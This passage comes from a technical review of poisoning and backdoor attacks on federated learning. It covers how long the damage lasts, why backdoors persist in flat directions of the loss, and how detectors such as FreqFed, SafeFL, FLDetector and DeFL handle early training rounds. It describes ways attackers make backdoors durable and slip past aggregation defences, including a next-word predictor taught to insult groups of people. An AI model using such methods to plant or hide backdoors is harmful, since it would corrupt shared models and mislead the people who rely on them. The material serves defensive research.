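where η is the learning rate, k is the number of training steps each client takes, and h is the curvature of the honest clients' loss, a measure of how sharply the loss bends as the parameter changes. The lower the curvature, the more weakly honest training pulls the parameter back, and at zero the damage stays.

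With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 1 and five steps per round, honest training removes about 5% of the remaining damage each round. Half is gone after 14 rounds, and only 0.2% is left after 125. If the curvature is 0.02, training removes only 0.1% per round, and 88% of the damage is left after 125 rounds. The same model can have damage in directions of both high and low curvature, so its ordinary accuracy may recover while it still misclassifies the images the attacker chose.

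In their experiments, the damage from effective attacks did lie almost entirely in directions with near-zero curvature. Non-IID data made this worse because a client that holds only a few classes trains only some of the parameters, which leaves more flat directions in which damage can remain.

Sun and colleagues' defence, FL-WBC, relies on honest clients to run it. During local training, each client looks for parameters whose gradients barely change from one step to the next, a sign that the loss is flat there, and adds random noise to them. The noise disrupts what the attacker has left in those parameters. For a single chosen image, the defence removed the attack's effect within one round when clients held similar data and within five when the data were non-IID, while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than 5%. Removing the effect within two rounds on non-IID data lowered accuracy by up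 to 15%. The defence doesn't need to identify the attacker, so it could deal with damage done before detection.

### Backdoors after the attacker leaves

Backdoors are well suited to being placed in flat directions because honest data don't normally contain the trigger, but early backdoors still faded quickly. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the backdoor's success rate drops below a threshold, set at 50%. In the paper's main test, 10 of 8,000 clients per round trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, and the attacker taught it to complete phrases about certain groups of people with insults. A standard backdoor's success rate dropped below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The paper's version, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, stayed above 50% for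 67 rounds and left traces for more than 170.

More recent backdoors last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds, after which only honest clients trained the model. The backdoor remained effective for over 1,000 rounds, while Neurotoxin and an older attack gradually faded in the same test. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds later. In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client planted a backdoor that kept a success rate of nearly 100% through 2,000 rounds under several defences, and worked for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

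Excluding the attacker late does little against such backdoors unless the server also repairs the model, for example by rolling it back. Early exclusion can help if the backdoor takes time to build. Zhang, Panda and colleagues found that the standard attack needed 40 rounds, with one malicious client in each, to work on every trigger they tried. If a detector had caught these clients after 5 or 10 poisoned updates, the backdoor would presumably have been weaker. Other attackers use a single round and scale up their updates so that the backdoor works immediately. The server then has to reject the first poisoned update, because excluding the attackers from the next round is too late.

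Backdoor lifespans from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers let the attacker take part once, others at fixed intervals and others in every round of an attack period, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences. Durability also depends strongly on whether malicious clients share the same poisoned data, a factor many researchers ignore. *Neurotoxin* used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which may have inflated its results.

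Dao and colleagues follow earlier work in starting the standard *BackFed* test only after the model has converged, when further training barely changes it. The test has 300 rounds of attack followed by 300 clean rounds. Starting this late makes durability results less useful for judging early detection, because a backdoor in a converged model has to survive only small honest updates, while one planted in round 5 would have to survive the largest ones. The test with an attack in the first 400 rounds suggests that some backdoors planted early can last, but 400 rounds is long compared with the delays that early detection aims for.

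### What explains the different results

The next table compares the experiments in which the attack stopped and honest training continued. It leaves out the early-phase attack of Yan and colleagues, which never stopped.

| Source | Attack | Poisoned rounds | Clean rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Label flipping | About 75 | About 125 | Recovered |
| Wei and colleagues | Data poisoning of one class | 120 | 80 | Recovered |
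| Mapakshi and colleagues | Label flipping | 3 | 3 or 4 | Convolutional network almost recovered |
| Mapakshi and colleagues | Model poisoning | 3 | 3 or 4 | Convolutional network still near guessing |
| Sun and colleagues | One image misclassified | 1 at a time | About 10 on average | Damage remained under the median and trimmed mean |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | Backdoor | 400 | Over 1,000 | Backdoor remained |
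| *SPA* | Backdoor | 100 | 900 | Backdoor remained |

The type of attack seems to matter most. Flipped labels contradict honest data, so the model could recover even from 120 rounds in which most updates were probably malicious. Backdoors, which honest data rarely contradict, persisted through far more clean rounds than the effects of flipped labels did.

When honest data contradict what an attack teaches the model, recovery depends on both the attack's strength and the number of rounds left. The convolutional network of Mapakshi and colleagues had the same few rounds to recover from each of two attacks, and it recovered only from the weaker one. With 100 more rounds, it might have recovered from both. A strong attack on overall accuracy may even do less harm at the start, when the model has learned little. If poison wipes out the model in round 5 of 200, the clients lose five rounds of work,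 provided that the model can then train as well as a new one. The theory of critical learning periods casts doubt on whether it can.

In Sun and colleagues' formula, cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes repair about ten times slower. A falling schedule therefore makes damage from late rounds last longer and limits how much early damage later rounds can undo. Federated training that continues indefinitely at a constant rate should recover better than a fixed run whose learning rate falls towards zero, except from damage in flat directions of the loss.

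Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Sun and colleagues call damage persistent when it lasts about ten rounds, which would count as a quick recovery in the 200-round experiment of Tolpegin and colleagues. Whether a backdoor counts as durable can depend on the success rate used as the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counts the rounds after an attack in which the backdoor's success rate was above various levels. Across nine versions of the attack and two settings, the rate was above 50% for at most 10 rounds but above 25% for between 272 and 387 rounds. Some of the successes at the lower level may be ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make.

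None of these experiments tests a strong untargeted attack confined to the first rounds and followed by a long clean period, which is the case where critical learning periods would matter most for early detection. Such a test would need to compare separate runs with the same attack at the start and in the middle of training, using the same number of poisoned updates and the same number of clean rounds afterward. If the early attack reduced final accuracy more, a server would have reason to accept more false alarms in the first rounds to catch attackers sooner.

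## Tests of what detectors can recognise in the first rounds

The amount of history a detector needs sets its shortest possible detection delay. Some detectors compare only the updates within a single round, so they can reject an update in round 1. Others compare updates with earlier ones and must wait until enough have accumulated. Researchers usually average a detector's error rates over a whole training run, so the first rounds barely affect the result. Most of the evidence about early detection therefore comes from how the detectors work and from side experiments.

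### Why the first rounds are hard

Honest updates tend to be largest, and to differ most from one another, at the start of training. In a simple model where the server keeps running totals, detecting an attacker who pushes steadily in one direction takes (z·s/d)² rounds, where z is the detection threshold in standard deviations, s is the honest noise and d is the size of the push. If the noise is three times as large in the first rounds as later, a push that would take 9 rounds to detect later takes 81, and the early phase is over by then. The server can immediately detect only an attacker who pushes much harder.

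Non-IID data make it unclear which updates are the outliers. Suppose 70 honest clients hold three kinds of data and their updates form groups of 24, 23 and 23, while 30 malicious clients send nearly identical updates. A server that accepts only the largest group keeps the malicious updates and discards all the honest ones. After fifty rounds without an attack, the server would have a record of the three honest groups and could identify the fourth as new, but in round 1 it has no earlier updates for comparison.

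Some defences get a baseline from data instead. FLTrust, an older detector, has the server train on its own small, clean dataset and accept only clients whose updates point in a similar direction. This works from round 1 if the server's data resemble the clients' data. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that a server can rarely know what its clients' data look like. In their test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, FLTrust flagged about a fifth of honest clients when there was no attack.

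Other defences, such as GShield, learn the baseline during a warm-up, which an attacker who is already active can poison. A test that assumes a clean warm-up has no attacker to detect in those rounds, so it leaves out the case that early detection is meant for.

Detecting attacks early is also difficult for a server that monitors the global model instead of the clients. The server could save work by inspecting individual clients only after a sudden rise in the model's loss. To recognise such a rise, it would have to know how much the loss normally varies from round to round, but early in training the loss changes quickly even without an attack.

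### Comparing the updates within one round

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *FreqFed*, present a detector that needs only the current round's updates. It borrows a tool from image compression, the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the grid, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. In each round, the server takes these steps:

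1. It applies the transform to the parameters that each client sends.
2. It keeps the low-frequency part, about an eighth of the resulting numbers.
3. It compares every pair of clients by the angle between their low-frequency parts.
4. It sorts the clients into groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
5. It averages the models in the largest group and ignores the others for that round.

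Fereidooni and colleagues argue that most of a model's "energy" lies in the low frequencies and that poisoning shifts it. This explanation is open to doubt because the neurons in many layers have no natural order, so which changes count as gradual, and therefore low-frequency, is partly arbitrary. A simpler explanation may be that all clients start from the same global model, so their parameters come in the same order, and the transform gives the server a shorter version of each model to compare.

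FreqFed can check for poisoning in round 1 without a warm-up, but it requires an honest majority. In Fereidooni and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 49% of clients malicious, an optimised untargeted attack lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 10.0% without a defence. Accuracy was 77.1% with FreqFed and 68.7% with the best of nine other defences. When 30% of clients planted a simple backdoor, its success rate was 100% without a defence and zero with FreqFed, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. FreqFed also stopped a backdoor in a system for detecting intrusions in household devices' traffic. Without FreqFed, the system missed 98.5% of the packets from a botnet (a network of hijacked devices).

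One of their experiments comes close to testing the first rounds. Each honest client had images of only one class, and all malicious clients sent the same or nearly the same model, hoping to form the largest group, which is the danger in the example with groups of 24, 23 and 23. Training started either from a pre-trained model or from random parameters, as in a real first round. Without a defence, the backdoor's success rate was 60.6% with 10% of clients malicious and 100% with 30% or more. With FreqFed, it was zero from both starting points, even with 49% malicious. The honest clients formed a single group although their data had no classes in common. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest clients move the model in a shared direction because they are all learning the same task, whereas the attackers add something new.

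The result suggests that a server can recognise at least a blatant backdoor without any history. But Fereidooni and colleagues report only the model's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate, not true or false positive rates or results by round. A detector that missed every attacker for ten rounds and then caught them all could also end with a backdoor success rate of zero, since a standard backdoor can fade within a few dozen clean rounds.

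### A test set built from the first 25 rounds

SafeFL, the detector that Dou and colleagues propose, also judges each client by its current model alone. To do so, it uses a set of artificial examples that the server has to build first:

1. In the first 25 rounds (30 for two of the five datasets), the server groups the clients' models with K-means, a standard clustering method. It averages the largest group and saves the resulting global model.
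2. The server then creates 100 artificial examples. It picks one of the first ten saved models at random, trains it on these examples for 15 steps and measures how far the result is from the model saved 15 rounds later. It adjusts the examples to reduce the distance and repeats this 5,000 times or more.
3. From then on, the server runs every client's model on the artificial examples in each round and computes its loss. Poisoned models should have a higher loss than honest ones.
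4. The server decides which models to accept. In one version, it accepts the half with the lowest losses and gives the best of them the most weight. In the other, it groups the losses and accepts the largest group.

Training a model on the artificial examples only has to change it in roughly the way that honest training did during the first 25 rounds, so that a poisoned model does badly on them. The examples don't have to look like the clients' photographs.

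In the standard test on CIFAR-10, 100 clients trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, for 1,500 rounds. Thirty of them were malicious and knew every honest client's model. They attacked in every round, including the first ones, so K-means was the only protection while the server was collecting models for its test set.

SafeFL's accuracy depends heavily on this first phase, which lasts 25 of the 1,500 rounds. When Dou and colleagues replaced K-means with another clustering method, mean-shift, in that phase only, the share of clients classified correctly over the whole run fell from 95–100%, depending on the attack, to 72–83%. Because 30% of clients were malicious, a detector that never flagged anyone would be right 70% of the time, so the change made SafeFL nearly useless against some attacks in the remaining 1,475 rounds. Early poisoning can apparently damage a detector as well as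 the model, although mean-shift may have failed by discarding too many honest clients rather than by accepting poisoned updates.

Dou and colleagues found that detection improved as the server used more saved models, with little further gain beyond 25. A server that started using its test set in round 10 would have fewer saved models to build it from, so it would make more mistakes.

The first phase is also riskier when only a few clients train in each round. In the earlier example with 10 malicious clients among 50, the attackers had a majority in about one round in 20, so the chance of at least one such round in the first 25 was 71%. One bad round may not spoil the test set, but a server that trusts the largest group would probably save a poisoned model. In the standard test, all clients took part in every round, so the attackers never had a majority. Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL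 still worked when they selected only some of the clients.

SafeFL never permanently excludes a client. It ignores a suspicious update for one round and evaluates the client again in the next, because attackers may behave well in some rounds and permanent removal would also affect honest clients. Detection delay therefore doesn't apply to it. The useful figure would be the share of poisoned updates it stops in each of the first rounds, but Dou and colleagues report only averages over all rounds, which reveal almost nothing about the first ones. A detector that flagged no clients in the first 25 of 1,500 rounds and then made no mistakes would still average 99.5%.

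### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past. Between two rounds the global model moves, and an honest client's update should change accordingly. The server predicts the new update as

predicted update = previous update + C × (movement of the global model)

where C describes how fast updates change as the model moves. The server estimates C from earlier rounds, using an approximation of the loss's curvature. A client's suspicion score is the average mismatch between its predicted and actual updates over a window of ten rounds. If the scores form more than one group, the server flags the group with the higher scores.

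Suppose the model has one parameter, which has just moved from 0 to 1, and C is −0.1. An honest client whose local optimum is 10 sends +1 in the first round and +0.9 in the second, as predicted, so its mismatch is zero. An honest client with unusual data, whose local optimum is 50, sends +5 and then +4.9. An outlier detector would flag this client, but its mismatch is also zero. A malicious client sends −9 and then −4. Its predicted second update is −9.1, so its mismatch is 5.1.

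Comparing clients with themselves therefore avoids one of the problems with non-IID data, but not all of them, because the server uses the same C for every client. If an honest client's updates change at a rate of −0.3, the server's prediction is off by 0.2 when the global model moves by 1 and by 1.0 when it moves by 5. The model moves furthest in the first rounds, so such clients look most suspicious then. The score also measures how inconsistent a client is, not how harmful it is, so a malicious client that sends −9 every time has a mismatch of only 0.1.

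In *FLDetector*'s experiments, 28% of clients were malicious and attacked from the first round. Detection began only in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds "may be unstable", so the shortest possible detection delay was 49 rounds. A ten-round window would have allowed detection much earlier. If each client took part in only one round out of ten, the server would need about 100 rounds to collect ten updates from each.

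Once the server has flagged the malicious clients, it removes them and restarts the training. This undoes any damage done before detection, including a backdoor that honest training would not have erased, but it also discards all the honest work done so far. With 100 clients that all take part in every round, a restart after 50 rounds discards 3,600 honest updates. That is a quarter of the honest work in a planned run of 200 rounds, but only about 3% in a run of 1,500. A detector that takes 50 rounds can therefore be acceptable when training is long and a restart is possible. The server also removes any honest clients it has flagged by mistake, and restarting doesn't bring their data back.

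### Forecasting all clients together

FLANDERS, the detector of Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecasts the models of all clients at once. The server puts them side by side in a matrix, with one column per client and one row per parameter. It predicts the next matrix from the last one:

predicted matrix = A × last matrix × B

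The matrix A describes how the parameters depend on one another, and B describes how the clients depend on one another. The server estimates both from past rounds, flags clients whose models are far from the forecast, and passes the rest to an ordinary aggregation rule. A has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters would give it a trillion entries, and the server would have to work with a small sample of them.

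A forecast needs at least one earlier round, so the earliest possible verdict is in round 2. Until then, the aggregation rule is the only protection. Estimates of A and B from so little history are also likely to be poor.

In FLANDERS, clients that didn't train in a round have no column in the matrix of client models, so the server fills the gap with the current global model. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, on average nine of the ten were absent from the round before. The forecast for those clients starts from the global model rather than from anything they sent, so FLANDERS can be used to assess even clients that have never taken part before.

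Gabrielli and colleagues designed FLANDERS to defend against attackers who can take over a client at any time, and argue that a defence should ideally exclude a client as soon as it sends its first malicious model. In their set-up, the attacker corrupts a new random set of clients each round, and malicious clients may outnumber honest ones. They report that FLANDERS made existing aggregation rules more robust in several non-IID settings. Karimireddy and colleagues' impossibility result rules out a guarantee against every such attack, so FLANDERS has to rely on poisoned models being harder to predict than honest ones.

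The researchers tested this assumption with one honest and one malicious client, which trained on handwritten digits for 50 rounds. For each client, they measured how much information its model in one round gave about its model in the next. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks they tried, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the comparison pools all 50 rounds, so it doesn't show whether the difference already existed in the first five rounds. They also assumed that the server had removed all poison from the global model before each new round, as an ideal detector would. An undetected attacker who is active from the start would also disturb the honest client's models and might make them less predictable.

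The table compares the four detectors.

| Detector | History it needs | Earliest verdict | Protection until then | Start of training in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqFed | None | Round 1 | None needed | One test compared random and pre-trained models |
| SafeFL | 25 or 30 global models | Round 1 by K-means, round 25 or 30 with the test set | K-means | Attack from round 1 |
| FLDetector | Ten rounds of updates | Round 50 in the experiments | A restart after detection | Attack from round 1 |
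| FLANDERS | At least one round of models | Round 2 | The aggregation rule | Test of predictability assumed a clean model in every round |

### The same attacks on different detectors

Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with seven other detectors, including FreqFed and FLDetector. The attacks they tested included the trim attack, an untargeted attack designed to get past the trimmed mean, and the scaling attack, a backdoor in which malicious clients multiply their updates. They also tested a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client plants only part of the trigger, and an adaptive attack, which adjusts its updates to the defence. The next table shows true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10 with 30 of 100 clients malicious, using the version of SafeFL that groups the losses.

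| Attack | SafeFL, true / false positives | FreqFed, true / false positives | FLDetector, true / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 0% | – / 19% | – / 35% |
| Trim | 100% / 0% | 96% / 14% | 98% / 5% |
| Scaling | 100% / 0% | 83% / 16% | 100% / 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 100% / 0% | 96% / 14% | 85% / 9% |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor | 100% / 3% | 87% / 17% | 66% / 30% |
| Adaptive | 97% / 6% | 73% / 14% | 80% / 13% |

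These rates correct what looks like a mistake in the paper, where the columns for false positives and false negatives seem to have changed places. With 30% of clients malicious, the share of correct verdicts has to be

1 − 0.7 × (false positive rate) − 0.3 × (false negative rate)

and the published figures generally fit this only after a swap. The clearest case is a test of FLDetector on another set of photographs. The paper gives a false positive rate of 100%, no false negatives and 70% correct verdicts. A detector that flags everyone would be right only about the 30% who are malicious. One that flags no one would be right about 70%, so FLDetector must have missed every attacker.

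SafeFL's other version accepts the half of the models with the lowest losses, but its reported results can't be right if it works as described. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, this rule flags at least 20 honest ones even if it catches every attacker, so its detection accuracy can't exceed 80%. Dou and colleagues report between 89% and 95% on CIFAR-10. They report 94% without an attack, when the rule would misclassify half of the clients.

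The version of SafeFL that groups the losses did best or tied for best among these three detectors in every row of the table. Its false positive rate of 6% under the adaptive attack means that the server ignores about four of 70 honest clients in each round. This average doesn't show whether the same clients are ignored each time. Little is lost if the mistakes are spread evenly, since each honest client then misses about one round in 17. But if the server ignores the same four clients in every round because their data are unusual, those data never reach the model.

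In the row without an attack, FLDetector flagged 35% of honest clients. In the trim attack with 10% of clients malicious, by contrast, 96% of its verdicts were correct. This is probably because FLDetector looks for two groups of scores. Attackers form one of the groups when they are present, but without them the server may split the honest clients in two. Dou and colleagues judged FLDetector's verdicts in every round and ignored flagged clients only for that round. The original FLDetector removes clients permanently, so mistakes like these would lose far more data.

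FreqFed also did worse here than in its developers' tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, a distributed backdoor succeeded on 63% of triggered images despite FreqFed. Fereidooni and colleagues had tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 0.4% of images, the same as without an attack. The datasets and settings differ, so both results can be correct. But both teams ranked their own detector best overall, which is a reason to discount both rankings. A simple backdoor also had a high success rate in the independent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that defences in general work less well than their developers' tests indicate.

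The measure researchers choose can also make a detector look better. Fereidooni and colleagues found that FLAME, an older detector that also groups updates, stopped a backdoor on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. But when Dou and colleagues tested FLAME without an attack, it flagged 43% of honest clients. Final accuracy can stay high despite so many false positives if the remaining clients hold similar data, so it is a poor guide to how much of the honest clients' contribution a detector keeps.

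The effect of non-IID data on these rates is less clear. Dou and colleagues varied how much clients' data differed on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, but they contradict themselves about which end means more difference. By their definition, 0.1 means that clients hold similar data on CIFAR-10, but they later use 0.1 as an example of extreme differences. Under the trim attack, 89% of FLDetector's verdicts were correct at 0.1 and all of them were at 0.9, so non-IID data helped it if the definition is right and hurt it if the later example is right.

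A separate test, in which each client had images of only three classes, is easier to interpret. Averaged over the six attacks, the share of correct classifications fell from 88% to 81% for FLDetector and from 98% to 97% for SafeFL. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately during training, and attributed the weakness of such defences to non-IID data. The paper's own method, FLForensics, is used only after the model has been trained and poisoned, when someone has found an input that it misclassifies. FLForensics then traces the error back to the clients responsible, and it identified the malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all experiments.

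## Experiments that vary when the defence begins to act

A server can start excluding clients in the first round or monitor them for a while before excluding any. Waiting gives it more evidence but also gives attackers time to poison the model. In the most direct comparison, from 2021, a server that waited ten rounds ended up with a better model than one that acted immediately. However, the experiment has serious weaknesses, and the designers of later defences disagree about whether to be strict early or late.

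### Starting in round 0, 10 or 40

Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, trained two image classifiers with ten clients each: a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients sent random numbers instead of real updates. In each round, the server measured every client's error on a few validation examples of its own, compared it with that client's error in the previous round, and removed clients that had stopped improving. The defence began in round 0, 10 or 40. Until then, the server averaged every update, including the malicious ones.

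In the constant attack, the same clients attacked in every round. In the "pretence" attack, they behaved honestly for a set number of rounds before attacking. In the randomised attack, they switched between honest and malicious behaviour at random. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at round 58.

| Attack | No defence | Start in round 0 | Start in round 10 | Start in round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
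| Constant | 75% | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Pretence | 89% | 96% | 97% | 90% |
| Randomised | 15% | 22% | 36% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, starting the defence in round 10 was 13 percentage points better than starting it immediately under the constant attack and 8 points better under the pretence attack, and made no difference under the randomised attack. Starting in round 40 was 10 points worse than starting in round 10 under the constant attack and 3 points worse under the randomised attack, but 2 points better under the pretence attack. Starting immediately did not beat starting in round 10 in any of the six comparisons.

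Al Mallah and colleagues argue that verdicts in the first rounds are often wrong, but that waiting too long gives attackers time to sabotage the model. The first claim is plausible because an honest client's error can rise when an attacker has damaged the global model it started from, and this test would then count that rise against the client.

Their own detection results fit the explanation poorly, though. They report precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and the true positive rate. When the defence started immediately on MNIST, precision was nearly always higher than the true positive rate, which happens only if missed attackers outnumber wrongly flagged honest clients. When it started in round 10, the wrongly flagged clients outnumbered the missed attackers. A score combining both measures hardly differed between the two starting times on MNIST, yet final accuracy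 differed by 10 points.

The explanation also depends on how long a removal lasts. The validation test comes from attestedFL, a defence that Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) presented in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*. In attestedFL, the server judges every client in each round and leaves the unreliable ones out of that round's average. If the timing experiment worked the same way, a wrong judgement in round 3 affected only round 3, and ten rounds of partly wrong judgements seem unlikely to do more lasting harm than ten rounds with no defence. Permanent removal would explain the result better, because honest clients removed by mistake in round 3 would still be missing in round 58.

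The two papers also describe the test differently. In attestedFL, the server flags a client only if its error rises, since an honest client may stop improving on validation examples that don't resemble its own data, whereas in the timing paper the server also flags a client whose error doesn't fall. The timing paper's stricter test would cause more false alarms, so part of the benefit of waiting may come from the test being too strict.

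Under the constant attack on MNIST, the undefended model was more accurate than the one defended from the start (75% against 72%). Either the defence did harm in its first rounds or the 3-point difference is within the range of chance. The accuracies come from a single round, and Al Mallah and colleagues note that accuracy was unstable when the number of attackers varied. They don't say how many of the ten clients were malicious. Every client had a copy of the same training set, so excluding an honest one lost no unique data, which makes false alarms look less harmful than they would be in practice.

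The description of the attack can't be quite right either. The random numbers supposedly had a standard deviation of 2 million. Averaged over ten clients, one such update would typically shift every parameter by about 200,000, which would make the model useless. The undefended model still reached 75%, so the real attack must have been milder. Random noise is also one of the easiest attacks to recognise, and it would probably take more than ten rounds to expose an attacker who imitates honest updates.

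Other tests in attestedFL have a clearer need for a waiting period because they track trends that the server can't judge from a single round. One checks whether a client's model is moving closer to the global model, and another checks whether the client's successive models resemble each other. The first also includes a warm-up because local models begin far from the global one. In one experiment on MNIST, Al Mallah and colleagues switched on all the tests after ten rounds and got better protection than from any single test, but they didn't repeat the experiment with other starting times.

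Saving computation is a weaker argument for delaying the defence. With 50 clients, attestedFL made each round about 2.8 times as long. Skipping its checks in 10 of 200 rounds would therefore shorten training by about 3%.

### Strict early, lenient later

DeFL, the 2023 defence based on critical learning periods, starts at once and is harshest at the beginning. In each round, it works as follows:

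1. For every client and every layer of the network, it estimates how much one training step would lower the loss. The estimate is the learning rate times the squared length of that layer's gradient, so each client gets one number per layer.
2. It averages these numbers over the clients and adds up the layers. If the total is at least 5% higher than in the previous round, the round counts as part of the critical learning period.
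3. In each layer, it compares the clients' numbers and marks the outliers.
4. It flags clients that are outliers in every layer. If there are none, it flags those that are outliers in all layers but one, and continues in this way until it has flagged somebody.
5. In a critical round, flagged clients have no influence on the global model. In other rounds, they keep a reduced weight.

The weight depends on the client's record:

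weight = (1 + clean rounds) / (2 + clean rounds + flagged rounds)

A client with ten clean rounds has a weight of 11/12, and one flagged ten times out of ten has a weight of 1/12.

Yan and colleagues tested DeFL with 128 clients and strongly non-IID data. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 32 clients, 4 of them malicious. Under four untargeted attacks designed to get past robust aggregation, DeFL's true positive rate was 97–100% and its false positive rate 1–9%. These rates are again averages over whole runs, not over the critical rounds alone. DeFL limited the damage better than the five defences they compared it with. In one attack on CIFAR-10 by attackers who knew the honest updates, the damage score was 7.5 with DeFL, 18.3 with FLDetector and 45.0 with the trimmed mean.

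The vote always flags at least one client, so without any attackers, the server would wrongly flag at least one honest client in 32, or 3%, in every round. The vote also stops as soon as it flags a client, so one conspicuous attacker might shield others that are outliers in fewer layers. In these tests, the malicious clients mostly sent similar updates, and the server caught them together.

In the experiment most relevant to timing, Yan and colleagues raised the 5% threshold to as much as 50%. This shortened the strict phase, yet accuracy changed little. They attribute this to the reduced weights, which continue to limit flagged clients after the strict phase ends. But if complete removal in the early rounds mattered as much as the theory behind DeFL implies, shortening that phase should have noticeably reduced accuracy.

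The weights probably provide most of the protection. An attacker flagged on its first appearance gets a weight of 1/3, while an honest client with a clean first round gets 2/3, so the 4 attackers' combined share of the average falls from 12.5% to 6.7%. If each client takes part in one round out of four, the attackers make their third appearance around round 12, and their share is then down to 3.4%. Removing them completely would add little protection. Alternatively, the few rounds that still counted as critical at a 50% threshold might have been the ones that mattered. A run without any strict phase, or with the strict phase moved to the middle of training, would show which explanation is right.

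Weights based on a long record react slowly when a client changes its behaviour. After an attacker has completed 20 clean rounds, the defence has to catch it 20 times before its weight drops to one half. If the attacker takes part in one of every four rounds, that takes about 80 rounds of training.

### Lenient early, strict later

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite schedule. It starts with a low threshold for trusting a client and raises it as the global model settles, because the variance of honest updates was 2.3 times as high in early rounds as after convergence. In the simple model with running totals, an attacker whom the server could catch in 9 rounds after convergence would take about 21 rounds to catch at the start.

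Each client has a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. The server trusts clients above a threshold and excludes those below half the threshold. It classes clients in between as suspicious and gives them a weight equal to their reputation divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a client at 0.35 has a weight of 0.7 and one at 0.20 is excluded.

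Younesi and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, some of which sent random noise. The table shows final accuracy.

| Version of FLARE | 5% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Without partial weights | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| Without the adaptive threshold | 85.8% | 79.7% |

Removing partial weights lowered performance more than removing any other component, by 8.7 points when 5% of clients were malicious and 8.4 points when 30% were. The weights probably help mainly by keeping useful updates from honest clients that look suspicious. If they mainly protected the model from attackers, the drop should have grown with the number of attackers. The same reasoning applies to the adaptive threshold, whose removal lowered performance by 6.4 and 5.4 points. However, the experiment compared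 the adaptive threshold with a fixed one, so it doesn't show that a threshold that becomes stricter works better than one that becomes looser.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) also describes a defence that becomes stricter over time. Clients train without a server and accept or reject their neighbours' models, and the largest difference they tolerate shrinks from round to round. In a comparison of three versions, one rejected many honest models and performed worse. Another accepted some malicious models late in training, when all models had moved closer together, but performed about as well as the full method.

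The paper also reports a result that favours being strict early in training. Under a strong untargeted attack, with the median as the only defence, the highest test error was 55% when the attack covered the first 1,000 of 2,000 rounds, 38% when it covered the last 1,000, and 63% when it lasted throughout training. The early attack left the model worse off even though 1,000 clean rounds followed. This is some of the best evidence that an early untargeted attack can cause lasting damage, but 1,000 rounds is a long time to leave an attacker undetected, and the result may not carry over to training with a server.

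Being strict only in the first rounds isn't enough either. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-Krum, the variant of Krum that keeps several updates, against an attack in which 20% of clients relabelled cats as dogs. Multi-Krum stopped the attack for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. Che and colleagues attribute this to all updates shrinking as the model converges, which makes honest and malicious ones harder to tell apart. But Wei and colleagues found that poisoned updates stay about the same size, so the failure may have another cause.

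Secure-CHG filters outliers strictly at first, then switches to weights based partly on each client's training loss. Che and colleagues expect malicious clients to keep a high loss because their task conflicts with everyone else's. But clients report this loss themselves, so an attacker could lie about it.

The two schedules are partly compatible. Early damage can last, so the server has reason to limit how much any client can change the model in the first rounds. It also has reason to postpone permanent decisions about clients, because detection is unreliable that early. It can do both by restricting the influence of doubtful updates while it collects evidence about their senders.

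### Watching without letting attackers in

In the 2021 experiment, the servers gave attackers' updates full weight during the observation period. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the global model unchanged until the server has observed updates from enough different clients. The method protects language models against clients that train on wrong words. From each update, the server records the changes to the normalisation layers, a small set of parameters that rescale the signals inside the network. Once it begins to combine updates, it compares new ones with the median of these records, which is reliable only if most of the recorded clients are honest.

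While the server holds the model fixed, attackers can't damage it and honest clients can't improve it. If 20 of 200 clients take part in each round and the server waits for records from 100 different clients, the model stays fixed for about six rounds, and the server uses about 120 updates only to look for attackers. This is a short delay in a run of several hundred rounds. The method fails if attackers can return under new identities or learn to imitate honest changes in the recorded layers. Li and colleagues assume they can do neither.

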